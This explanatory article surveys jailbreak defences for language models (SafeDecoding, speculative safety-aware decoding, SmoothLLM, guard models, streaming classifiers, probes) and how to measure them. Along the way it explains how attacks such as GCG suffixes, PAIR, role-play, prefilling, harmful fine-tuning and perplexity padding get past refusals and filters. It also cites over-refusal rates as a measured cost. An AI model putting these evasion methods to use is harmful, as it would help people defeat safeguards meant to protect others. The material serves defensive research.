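# Three ways to defend language models against jailbreaks: tuning safety neurons, changing the output distribution and detecting harmful content

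## What is a jailbreak, and where can a defence act?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to give an answer it would normally refuse. Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Llama to refuse requests for things like phishing emails or bomb-making instructions, but a jailbreak makes the same request in a form that the model answers. Some jailbreaks are role-plays that a person wrote by hand, and others are strings of near-gibberish that a program found by searching.

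Researchers have proposed many defences, including three kinds that work in different ways. Output-distribution modification changes the probabilities from which the model picks its words. Harmful-content detection classifies the prompt, the answer or the model's internal activity, and blocks whatever it flags. Neuron-targeted tuning retrains only the few internal units that seem to be responsible for refusal.

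### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (or MLP) then works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, write one layer, leaving out some rescaling, as

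$$\tilde{h} = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \tilde{h} + \mathrm{FFN}(\tilde{h})$$

The neurons that matter for tuning defences sit in the feed-forward block. In its simplest form, the block multiplies the incoming vector by one matrix to produce a larger set of values, applies a nonlinear function to them, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original size. Each value in the middle is the activation of one neuron, and the matching row of the second matrix is what that neuron adds to the vector when it is active. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (Zhao, Ke and Huang, 2025) defines a neuron as that row. Other researchers count neurons using other matrices, so "0.3% of neurons" can mean different things in different papers.

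After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. These probabilities are the output distribution. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, write the probability of the *n*-th token as

$$p(x_n \mid x_{1:n-1}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x_n \mid x_{1:n-1})\big)$$

where *f* stands for the scores and $x_{1:n-1}$ for all the text so far. A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable, while top-*k* sampling draws at random from the *k* most probable. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the whole computation again, until it reaches an end marker or a length limit.

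So refusal or compliance emerges token by token, rather than being decided before the model starts writing. The first few tokens strongly affect the rest, and an answer that opens with "Sure, here is" usually goes on to comply.

### Refusal training and the attacks on it

Developers teach models to refuse by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on chosen examples. Behrouzi and colleagues describe the usual data as harmful prompts paired with refusals and harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. Training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces those pairings. Other methods train on human preferences between answers. Both approaches mostly shift probability from one kind of answer to another. The knowledge needed for a harmful answer can remain in the weights, and a jailbreak makes that answer more likely again.

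Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, an open benchmark of attacks and defences, state the attacker's task formally. Given a harmful goal *G*, find a prompt *P* such that

$$\mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P), G) = \mathrm{True}$$

The judge is part of the definition, so nobody can report a success rate without first choosing one. Six attacks turn up again and again in tests of defences:

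| Attack | What the attacker does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) | Appends a machine-optimised string of odd tokens | Weights |
| PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) | Has a second language model keep rewording the request | Prompts only |
| AutoDAN | Evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm | Weights |
| AIM ("Always Intelligent and Machiavellian") | Pastes the request into a fixed role-play | Prompts only |
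| DeepInception | Sets the request inside a made-up story | Prompts only |
| Random search | Tries random changes to a suffix on a fixed template | Token probabilities |

How well an attack works depends heavily on the model. Chao and colleagues ran four of the six attacks on Vicuna and Llama-2, two open-weight chat models from 2023 that defence papers often use. With no defence, AIM succeeded for 90% of harmful requests on Vicuna and for none on Llama-2, while random search succeeded for about 90% on both. A 0% success rate for AIM on Llama-2 is therefore no evidence that a defence works, because the attack already fails without one.

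### Following one request through the system

Suppose someone sends a hosted chatbot a request for a phishing email, wrapped in a role-play.

Other software can inspect the prompt before it reaches the model. A perplexity filter measures how improbable the text is and rejects gibberish like that produced by GCG. A guard model, a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, classifies the prompt by its meaning instead. Some defences at this point paraphrase the prompt or add a reminder to answer responsibly, rather than blocking it.

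If the prompt gets through, the model processes it with weights that the developer may already have changed to resist jailbreaks, for example by retraining the whole model or by using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. SafeTuning, by Zhao and colleagues, and NeST change only the safety neurons. Circuit breakers, another training method, disrupt the internal representations that lead to harmful answers.

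While the model is running, a monitor can check its activations for signs of a jailbreak. A modified decoding rule can also change the next-token probabilities before the program picks a token, as SafeDecoding does.

A defence can also act on the finished answer, using a classifier or guard model to check it and replace it with a stock refusal. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of such outside filters or "guardrails", that an attacker must then both get the model to produce harmful text and get that text past the filter. However, the user has to wait for the check as well as the answer.

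These four places are easy to tell apart, but researchers classify defences in different ways. Xu and colleagues divide defences into detection and mitigation. Zhao and colleagues divide them into prompt-based and decoding-based, although their abstract refers to "modifying output distributions or detecting harmful content". Wang and colleagues sort guardrails by whether they act before, during or after the model's processing.

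The schemes classify SmoothLLM differently. This defence sends several randomly altered copies of the prompt to the model and takes a vote over the answers. Xu and colleagues classify it as detection, Zhao and colleagues as decoding-based, and Wang and colleagues as post-processing. Each label is defensible, since the method alters prompts, runs the model repeatedly and decides from the results. Circuit breakers are also hard to classify, because Wang and colleagues list them among the guardrails that act during processing, though they are put in place through training. A claim that "decoding-based" defences beat "prompt-based" ones therefore means little unless the reader knows which methods are in each group.

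### What the attacker can reach

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows and can access. Behrouzi and colleagues assume a hosted model, where the attacker can send prompts and read answers, and may know roughly how the defence works, but never sees the weights, gradients or activations. Security researchers call this black-box access, while white-box access includes the weights. Random search attacks need a level of access between the two, because they use the token probabilities that some services return with the text.

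Where a defence acts matters a great deal for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A person running such a model can leave out the filter, restore the ordinary decoding rule, or retrain the weights. A defence inside the weights is at least included in the download, though further training could undo it. Attackers who lack a closed model's weights can partly compensate by optimising a GCG suffix on an open model and sending it to the closed one, as Chao and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

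It also matters whether the attacker responds to the defence. A static attack is a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, often ones that someone collected against the undefended model. An adaptive attack adjusts to the particular defence it faces. Static tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and a good deal of the published evidence consists of them. Chao and colleagues, whose own table of defences reuses old prompts in this way, warn that the results give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. (The words can mislead: Wang and colleagues use "static" and "dynamic" for defences, according to whether the defence alters the prompt.)

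### Counting successes

The standard measure of a defence is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of jailbreak attempts that get a harmful answer, as judged by a stated method. A lower rate is safer, but what counts as an attempt varies from paper to paper.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that published ASRs usually count harmful goals met, not individual attacks that worked. If the attacker has many tries at each goal and one hit is enough, the rate climbs by arithmetic alone. With a chance *p* of success per try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

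$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

At *p* = 1% and *K* = 392, the chance of at least one success is 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison, in which one attack sampled 392 answers per goal and scored 89%, while GCG had one answer per goal and scored 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama-2-7B up to 50 times each at a very random sampling setting, and got at least one success on 83% of them. An ASR is almost impossible to interpret without the number of tries.

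Then someone or something has to judge each answer. The cheapest judge is a list of refusal phrases: if "Sorry, I cannot" or the like appears, the attack failed, and otherwise it succeeded. Off-topic rambling counts as a jailbreak under this rule, and an answer that apologises and then complies counts as safe. A more expensive judge is a language model with instructions to rate the answer. A guard model can do the job as well. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and answers:

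| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The refusal list performs terribly here, though the test probably makes it look somewhat worse than it is. A third of the examples came from a set of harmless prompts, and a proper answer to a harmless prompt contains no refusal for the list to find. However, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) also reports dropping keyword judges after they made frequent errors in pilot runs. SafeDecoding and SafeTuning both use keyword lists to calculate their attack success rates, though each paper adds a harm score from a language model.

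Keyword judges are crude, but they have some value for ranking models. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compares a keyword judge with a language-model judge on 38,947 answers from 79 models. The two gave different absolute rates but ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. It is less clear whether they would also rank defences similarly, because a defence can change the style of a model's answers, and style causes judges to make mistakes.

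Chouldechova and colleagues put the problem in one line. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It reports 60% for one and 46% for the other, because its mistakes lean in different directions.

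Even the better judges may do badly on attacked models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to audit four automated judges and found that they did little better than chance on average. In one comparison, the attack that had looked strongest came out weakest after correction for false alarms. However, the human labellers saw only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The audit therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that many reported successes are not real. It also did not test defended models, and judges might make more errors on the meaningless text that defences such as circuit breakers can make a model produce.

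If the same guard model serves as both the defence and the judge, it will have blocked most of what it would have counted as harmful, so the ASR falls almost automatically. For this reason, Chao and colleagues bar submissions to their benchmark from using its judge.

A model can get a low ASR by refusing every request. Over-refusal means refusing or blocking harmless requests, and for filters researchers often report it as a false positive rate. To measure it, Chao and colleagues matched each of their 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, they paired a request to plan a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that had misused donations. Some of the harmless requests are borderline, and developers might reasonably disagree about whether a model should answer them. Vicuna refused 9% of the harmless requests with no defence added, while Llama-2 refused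 more than 60%.

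## How does changing the output distribution stop a jailbreak?

A jailbreak usually leaves refusal possible but makes it less likely than compliance. Xu and colleagues found that when Vicuna and Llama-2 were under attack, words that open a refusal were still among the likely next tokens. In their example, a GCG suffix makes "Sure" by far the most probable first word of Vicuna's answer, but "I", "Sorry" and "As" (the start of "As an AI language model") are still among the candidates. Their defence, SafeDecoding, raises the probability of the refusal words and lowers that of "Sure" before the program picks one.

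This helps because a model that begins with "Sorry" usually goes on to refuse, although it sometimes gives the instructions anyway.

### Why the first few tokens decide so much

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) tested how the opening of an answer affects the rest of it. The researchers gave 330 harmful requests to the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which have had no refusal training. GPT-4 judged 68.6% of Llama's answers and 85.4% of Gemma's to be harmful. When the researchers forced every answer to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the harmful share fell to 2.1% for Llama and 1.0% for Gemma. Both models had learned from ordinary text that instructions seldom follow such an apology.

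Refusal training can therefore take a shortcut. It only has to make a refusing first phrase likely, and what the model already knows about language does the rest. To see whether real training takes the shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions at each position in a harmful answer. They used the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

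$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{aligned}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_x \pi_{\text{aligned}}(x)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(x)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token *x*, and the result is zero when the two models agree exactly. The result was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a few words of a harmful answer are in place, the safety-trained model continues much as the one without safety training would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

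They attribute this partly to the training data. People who write example answers do not write ones that start out harmful and then switch to a refusal. When training instead scores the model's own answers, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening that could be penalised. Later work attributes the problem to the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight. According to a derivation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), the later tokens of a refusal contribute little to the gradient because the base model would already continue a refusal once it had started, so nearly all the learning happens on the opening tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also reports that the training signal is strong at early positions and weakens at later ones.

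Attackers exploit this with prefilling attacks, in which they write the first words of the model's answer and leave the model to finish it. When Qi and colleagues prefilled more and more tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%. GCG instead searches for a suffix that makes the model as likely as possible to open with words like "Sure, here is". Fine-tuning can also undo the safety training. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most.

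Most of these measurements come from small chat models of 2023 and 2024. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, accepts that the evidence fits the idea of shallow alignment in selected models and settings, but does not accept that safety training changes only a model's style. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, then reads the model's activations at that point. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart the later the marker came, so a model can have a clear internal signal of harm long after it has stopped acting on it.

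Shallowness also helps defenders, because if the opening of an answer determines the rest, a defence can change only that short opening.

### SafeDecoding, step by step

Xu and colleagues first make a more cautious copy of the model, which they call the expert. They collected 36 harmful queries from 18 categories, sampled two answers to each from the model itself, and kept the answers that GPT-4 classified as explicit refusals. Fine-tuning the copy on these examples, at most 72 in total, takes under a minute with LoRA.

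The expert must be trained on refusals written by the model itself. Refusals from a public collection would teach the expert to start sentences differently, so the two models' lists of likely tokens would overlap less and the mixture might choose words that make no sense. Dolphin was built without refusal training and rarely refused, so Xu and colleagues obtained its refusals with a system prompt that instructed it to reject everything.

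When a prompt arrives, both models compute their next-token probabilities. SafeDecoding takes the *k* most probable tokens from each and increases *k* until the two lists have at least *c* tokens in common, with *c* = 5 in the main experiments. Only the shared tokens are eligible. Each of them gets a new weight:

$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\big(p'(x) - p(x)\big)$$

*p* is the original model's probability, *p′* is the expert's, and α sets the strength. The rule returns the original model's probabilities at α = 0 and the expert's at α = 1. Xu and colleagues use α = 3, which exaggerates the changes from fine-tuning well beyond the expert's own probabilities. A last step scales the weights so that they sum to one.

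Suppose, with invented numbers and only three shared tokens to keep the sum short, that the two models rate the first word of an answer like this:

| Token | Original | Expert | Weight at α = 3 | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| "I" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The weight for "Sure" is 0.60 + 3 × (0.45 − 0.60) = 0.15. The expert alone would still have opened with "Sure", because 0.45 is higher than 0.30. Tripling the difference between the two models puts "I" ahead. On a harmless request, the two models should roughly agree, so the correction is close to zero and the answer hardly changes.

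With α = 3, the rule simplifies to 3*p′* − 2*p*, which is negative whenever the expert gives a token less than two-thirds of its original probability. If the expert had cut "Sure" to 0.30, the token's weight would have been −0.30, which is not a valid probability. Drops that large are presumably common under attack, since the expert is trained to create them. Xu and colleagues write that they normalise the values but do not specify how they handle negative ones.

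Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, mention softmax as one way to turn the weights into probabilities. Softmax can handle negative weights, but it also brings the probabilities closer together. The weights in the table would become 0.26, 0.46 and 0.28, so "Sure" would still have about a one-in-four chance. Another option is to set negative weights to zero. Both methods leave the same token on top, so the choice makes no difference if the program always takes the top token, as it did in Xu and colleagues' main tests. It would matter for a chatbot that samples at random.

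SafeDecoding switches off after *m* = 2 tokens, and the original model writes the rest of the answer. Applying the rule to the whole answer would make the model too cautious and require running two models throughout. Stopping after two tokens keeps the extra running time to a few percent.

SafeDecoding requires access to the model's next-token probabilities and to its weights, which are used to fine-tune an expert copy of the model. Developers and anyone running an open-weight model have both, but customers of a closed chatbot usually have neither. Because the defence includes fine-tuning, changing the output distribution and retraining the model are less distinct than their names suggest.

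### Settings, and answers that refuse and then comply

Xu and colleagues tested how much the method depends on α, *m* and *c* by varying each on Vicuna. Attack success fell as each value rose, then levelled off at about α = 3, *m* = 2 and *c* = 7. (The main experiments used *c* = 5, slightly short of the plateau.) With top-*p* sampling, which draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*, the defence became somewhat weaker as *p* rose, because a random draw can pick a token whose probability the rule had lowered. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) objects that methods of this kind often need hand-tuned settings and behave erratically on borderline prompts.

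A more informative experiment used the expert without the original model. On Vicuna, the expert alone let through 18% of PAIR attacks, compared with 4% for SafeDecoding. It also gave worse answers because it had begun to refuse harmless requests. It scored 3.46 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of answer quality, while plain Vicuna scored 6.70 and SafeDecoding scored 6.63. Mixing the two models for two tokens thus avoided most of the loss in answer quality caused by fine-tuning.

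Xu and colleagues also tried using the expert as a classifier to detect jailbreak prompts, but DeepInception still succeeded 98% of the time and AutoDAN 70%. The same fine-tuning was far more effective when used to shift the output probabilities.

The main failure they report happens because the defence stops early. In 31 of 250 responses, the model refused at first and then complied. One in eight is a lot for a safety measure, though they call such cases rare. In their example, Guanaco, another open-weight chat model, is given a DeepInception prompt that asks for nested stories about designing a weapon. Guanaco apologises that it cannot create a story with more than five characters, then offers an overview of how the characters might discuss the weapon.

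A keyword judge scores that answer as safe. For this model and attack, the keyword judge measured a 2% attack success rate under SafeDecoding, while GPT-4 gave the same answers an average harm score of 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.34 without the defence. SafeDecoding therefore did help, but much less than one would conclude from the 2% success rate.

### Defending beyond the opening

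A defence that acts on the opening of an answer does little when the attacker has already written that opening. Wang, Zhu and Cheng tested this with prefilling attacks, which force the model to start with the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer. SafeDecoding made almost no difference. Their alternative, Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD), stays active for the whole answer and uses a much smaller expert, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama.

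They first fine-tuned TinyLlama with a method from Qi and colleagues, whose training examples begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. This teaches the model to refuse even after it has started to give a harmful answer. Using the small model directly in SafeDecoding's formula did not work, because a high α made the large model less capable and a low α left it unprotected.

SSD avoids this by changing its rule as the answer proceeds. The small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. This technique, speculative sampling, is normally used only to speed up generation, but SSD also uses it to measure risk. Over each block of seven tokens, SSD calculates the match ratio, the share of tokens that the small model drafted and the combined distribution accepted. The ratio stays high on harmless requests, because the two models mostly agree,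 and drops on a jailbreak, because the small model tends to refuse while the large one complies.

When agreement is high, SSD chooses from the tokens that both models rank highly, much as SafeDecoding does, but falls back on the large model's own list if the shared tokens don't include that model's highest-ranked ones. When agreement is low, it chooses from the tokens that either model ranks highly, because refusal words may no longer be near the top of the original model's list forty tokens into a harmful answer. SafeDecoding relies on their being there, and choosing only from shared tokens would exclude them if they weren't.

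Attack success rates under prefilling were as follows. "Deep training" means fine-tuning the large model itself with Qi and colleagues' recipe.

| Defence | Llama-2-7B, 10 tokens forced | Llama-2-7B, 40 tokens | Vicuna, 10 tokens | Vicuna, 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 35% | 68% | 66% |
| SafeDecoding | 34% | 33% | 65% | 65% |
| Deep training | 1% | 10% | 21% | 25% |
| SSD | 4% | 10% | 11% | 15% |

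SSD was designed to stop prefilling attacks, so the comparison favours it. On Vicuna it did slightly worse than SafeDecoding against GCG, PAIR and DeepInception, which Wang, Zhu and Cheng attribute to a difference in conversational style between Vicuna and TinyLlama. It also lowered Llama-2-13B's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 32.3% to 26.5%, while SafeDecoding lowered it by less than one percentage point. SSD's small model has to share the large model's vocabulary, and the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. Still, the results in the table make SafeDecoding hard to recommend for any service that lets users write the start of an answer.

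The same experiments also measured over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that touch on sensitive subjects. A language-model judge found that Llama-2-7B wrongly refused 20.0% of them with no defence, 20.8% with SSD and 28.4% with SafeDecoding. By keyword matching, SafeDecoding's figure was 65.6%. The most likely explanation is that SafeDecoding often makes the model open with a refusal phrase and then answer the question anyway, which would be the refuse-then-comply pattern again, but on harmless requests.

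Other recent designs also check more than the first two tokens. Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *SecDecoding*, run two small models, one ordinary and one tuned for safety, and use how much they diverge at each token to set how strongly to steer the large model. ShieldHead, as described in *TrajGuard* (2026), adds a small scoring layer to the model's output and removes high-risk candidates at every step. *Root Defense Strategies* evaluates the tokens the model has already written, on the grounds that a single check on the prompt is less reliable and more likely to block harmless requests.

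*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead keeps the intervention early. The model starts with a short assessment of the request, rather than a refusal phrase, and then makes a decision that controls the rest of the answer. The effect of training, again measured by KL divergence, is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision and then fades. The defence therefore no longer depends on a phrase like "I cannot". An attacker who can prefill an answer could presumably prefill a favourable assessment too, though this would take more than one word.

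### Voting over altered prompts

SmoothLLM, the voting defence that Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes the prompt rather than the token probabilities. It randomly inserts or replaces characters in several copies of the prompt, then refuses or complies according to the majority of the model's answers.

This defence relies on small changes to the text, which can break machine-optimised attacks because their strings tend to be fragile, according to *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026). A few typos usually leave the request itself understandable, so once the attack suffix stops working, the model receives a misspelt harmful request and refuses it.

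Two later papers also disagree about how to classify SmoothLLM. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) classes it as input preprocessing, while *DoubtProbe* (2026) puts it in the same family as SafeDecoding. SmoothLLM doesn't change the model's probabilities for any one prompt, but it modifies the output distribution in a broader sense, because the final answer depends on how the model responds to many neighbouring prompts. Unlike SafeDecoding, it works on a closed model through an ordinary interface.

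Voting magnifies the tendency of the individual copies. Suppose each altered copy independently has a 70% chance of producing a refusal. With ten copies and a rule that complies only if more than half of the answers comply, the system refuses about 95% of the time. If each copy refuses only 30% of the time, the system refuses about 15% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy. So the alteration has to break most copies of the attack before voting can help.

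It can also break harmless prompts. When Lin and colleagues randomly changed the words in a request for a letter written entirely in lowercase, Vicuna wrote the letter with normal capitals. Their defence, DR-Smoothing, disrupts each copy of the prompt, then paraphrases, summarises, translates or spell-checks it to turn it back into normal language before running the model. In the better of its two versions, a small neural network chooses which repair to apply. If the vote favours compliance, the model answers the original question.

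On Vicuna, with attack prompts made against the undefended model, the results were:

| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
| DR-Smoothing | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that combines jailbreak strategies, and Erase-and-Check is a filter that searches parts of the prompt for adversarial text. The last column gives accuracy on a set of harmless requests with checkable requirements. SmoothLLM is very good against GCG but mediocre against the two attacks that use readable language, because they contain no fragile string to disrupt. It also cuts instruction-following roughly in half. The repair step recovers nearly all of that loss and also blocks more attacks, although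 Erase-and-Check stops more of the PAIR prompts. When Lin and colleagues let PAIR search against the defended model, its success rate rose only slightly, from 20% to 22% for DR-Smoothing and from 52% to 60% for SmoothLLM.

The "guaranteed" in their title needs some care. They prove that the system refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if each altered copy produces a refusal with probability *r*, where

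$$r \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}}$$

and *N* is the number of copies. For ten copies and a 95% guarantee, *r* has to be at least 89%. (The direct calculation above shows that 70% is enough, so the bound is rather loose.) But nobody knows *r* for an attack that has not yet appeared. The theorem describes how voting turns one refusal rate into another, and gives no assurance that a new jailbreak will fail.

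Lin and colleagues also tested a version with two copies, which needs less compute but for which the formula would require a refusal rate of 137%. In practice, GCG succeeded against it at most 1% of the time, compared with 49.4% for the undefended model. With two copies, "more than half" means both, so the system refuses if either copy does. In general, Lin and colleagues found that the amount of disruption affected the success rate more than the number of copies did. Against GCG, at least, most of the protection seems to come from breaking the suffix, and the vote adds little.

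## How does detecting harmful content stop a jailbreak?

A detector blocks content that looks harmful without changing the model's probabilities. Unlike SmoothLLM, it doesn't need to disrupt the attack, so it can also work on attacks written in readable language. The simplest detectors compute one statistic about the prompt, and the most elaborate monitor the whole conversation as the model writes.

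### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter measures only how odd a prompt is. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a language model gives to each token of a text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \frac{1}{\sqrt[n]{p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and $p_1$ to $p_n$ are their probabilities, each given the text before it. If every token in a prompt has a probability of 1/20, the prompt's perplexity is 20. Suppose an attacker adds 20 tokens of GCG gibberish, each with a probability of 1/10,000, to a request of 20 such tokens. The perplexity of the whole prompt rises to about 447, and a filter with a limit of 200 rejects it.

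Because perplexity is an average, an attacker can lower it by adding ordinary text. Putting 380 ordinary tokens before the same gibberish reduces it to about 27. A filter can counter this by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately, but that doesn't help when the whole prompt is fluent. Wang and colleagues note that perplexity filters only work against GCG and similar attacks with unreadable suffixes. PAIR's prompts come from a language model, which tends to pick probable words, so they may have lower perplexity than a real user's hurried typing. A filter can also wrongly flag harmless prompts that contain computer code or rare languages, because these can have high perplexity.

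### Asking the model to check itself

Catching a fluent attack requires some ability to interpret text, which the protected model already has. In self-examination, a program sends the model's finished answer back to it in a new conversation, asks whether the answer is harmful, and withholds the answer if the model replies yes. This needs no training. The new conversation also doesn't include the jailbreak prompt, so the prompt can't directly affect the verdict.

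How well this works depends on the model. *From "Sure" to "Sorry"* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a version called ECSO on models that accept images as well as text. Across three kinds of attack, with false positives capped at 5%, ECSO detected 42% to 63% of attacks on a model named LLaVA and 12% to 76% on another, Janus-pro.

Intention Analysis applies a similar idea to the prompt, asking the model to state the purpose of a request before answering it. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, found that this cut PAIR's success rate from 88% to 32% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99% to 89% on Qwen-2.5-7B. The model often missed the hidden harm when it stated the purpose. When they fine-tuned the two models to work out intentions, PAIR's success rate fell to 19% on Llama and 22% on Qwen.

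### Guard models and their thresholds

To train a guard model, developers write a policy that lists the categories of forbidden content, collect prompts and answers, and label each one as safe or unsafe. They then fine-tune a language model, often a fairly small one, to read the text and produce the right label as its next word.

Well-known guard models differ mainly in what they label. Meta's Llama Guard identifies the category that the text violates. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, also labels whether an answer is a refusal. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a label between safe and unsafe for controversial text, and one version checks answers token by token.

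A guard model produces its label from next-token probabilities, so the probability of "unsafe" can serve as a score. The operator picks a threshold and blocks everything that scores above it. One way to choose the threshold is to run the guard on ordinary conversations and find the value at which it flags an acceptably small share. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, did this with WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and set the share at 0.1%. A lower threshold would have caught more jailbreaks but also blocked more harmless users, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

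Even a small false positive rate matters because harmful prompts are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million prompts are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It flags 950 harmful prompts and 4,995 harmless ones. Only 16% of the flagged prompts are harmful, so an operator who banned every flagged user would mostly ban innocent people.

On a benchmark where half the prompts are harmful, 99.5% of the same filter's flags would be correct. In the real traffic, catching all 1,000 harmful prompts would raise the share of correct flags only from 16% to 17%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% instead would raise that share to 66%.

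Guard models can still fail against a persistent attacker. Yeo and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation classifier to protect safety-trained models, but the PAIR attack succeeded for more than half of the harmful requests. The OpenAI classifier, which checked both prompts and answers, also caused noticeably more refusals of harmless requests.

The detectors could miss far fewer than half of all jailbreak attempts and still produce this result, because PAIR had up to 45 tries at each request (15 in each of three rounds) and needed only one success. If the tries were independent, a system that stopped 98.5% of them would still fail on about half of the requests. The tries aren't quite independent, because PAIR rewords its prompts in response to earlier answers. The result is bad news for services that allow unlimited retries, but it is less informative about any single attempt.

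### Prompts, finished answers and streams

A filter on the prompt can block a request before the model uses any computing power on it. However, the prompt may not look harmful. An attacker can split a request into innocent-looking questions over several messages, and a filter that reads one message at a time will not flag any of them. Wang and colleagues call detectors that consider the whole conversation "session-level".

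Wang and colleagues also distinguish the attack success rate from the pass guardrail rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that the filter lets through. The pass guardrail rate can be much higher, because the model may refuse a prompt that the filter missed. The attack success rate alone can therefore make the filter look more effective than it is.

A filter that runs on the finished answer checks exactly what the user would get. But chatbots usually display answers as they write them, and this filter requires holding the text back until the end. A streaming detector instead scores the answer so far at every token, or every few tokens, and stops the answer once the score passes the threshold.

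Streaming makes training harder, because the labels describe complete answers while the detector has to judge incomplete ones. Two answers might begin with the same paragraph of ordinary chemistry, but only one then explains how to make a weapon. Standard training pushes the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%, even though nothing in it is harmful.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, also from Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a streaming detector by adding a small scoring layer to a language model. Early in training, the score at each token has to predict the label of the whole answer. Training then gradually switches to using the highest score so far. This matches how the detector works in use, because an answer stays cut off once the detector has stopped it. Bugs in the surrounding software can undermine the detector. One attack seemed to have beaten the system completely,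 until Sharma and colleagues found a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the detector had flagged an answer.

### Reading the model's activations

A guard model processes text that the protected model has already processed. A probe avoids the duplication by using the protected model's own activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation vector *h* by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

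$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A probe adds very little computation, but only someone who has access to the model's internals can use one.

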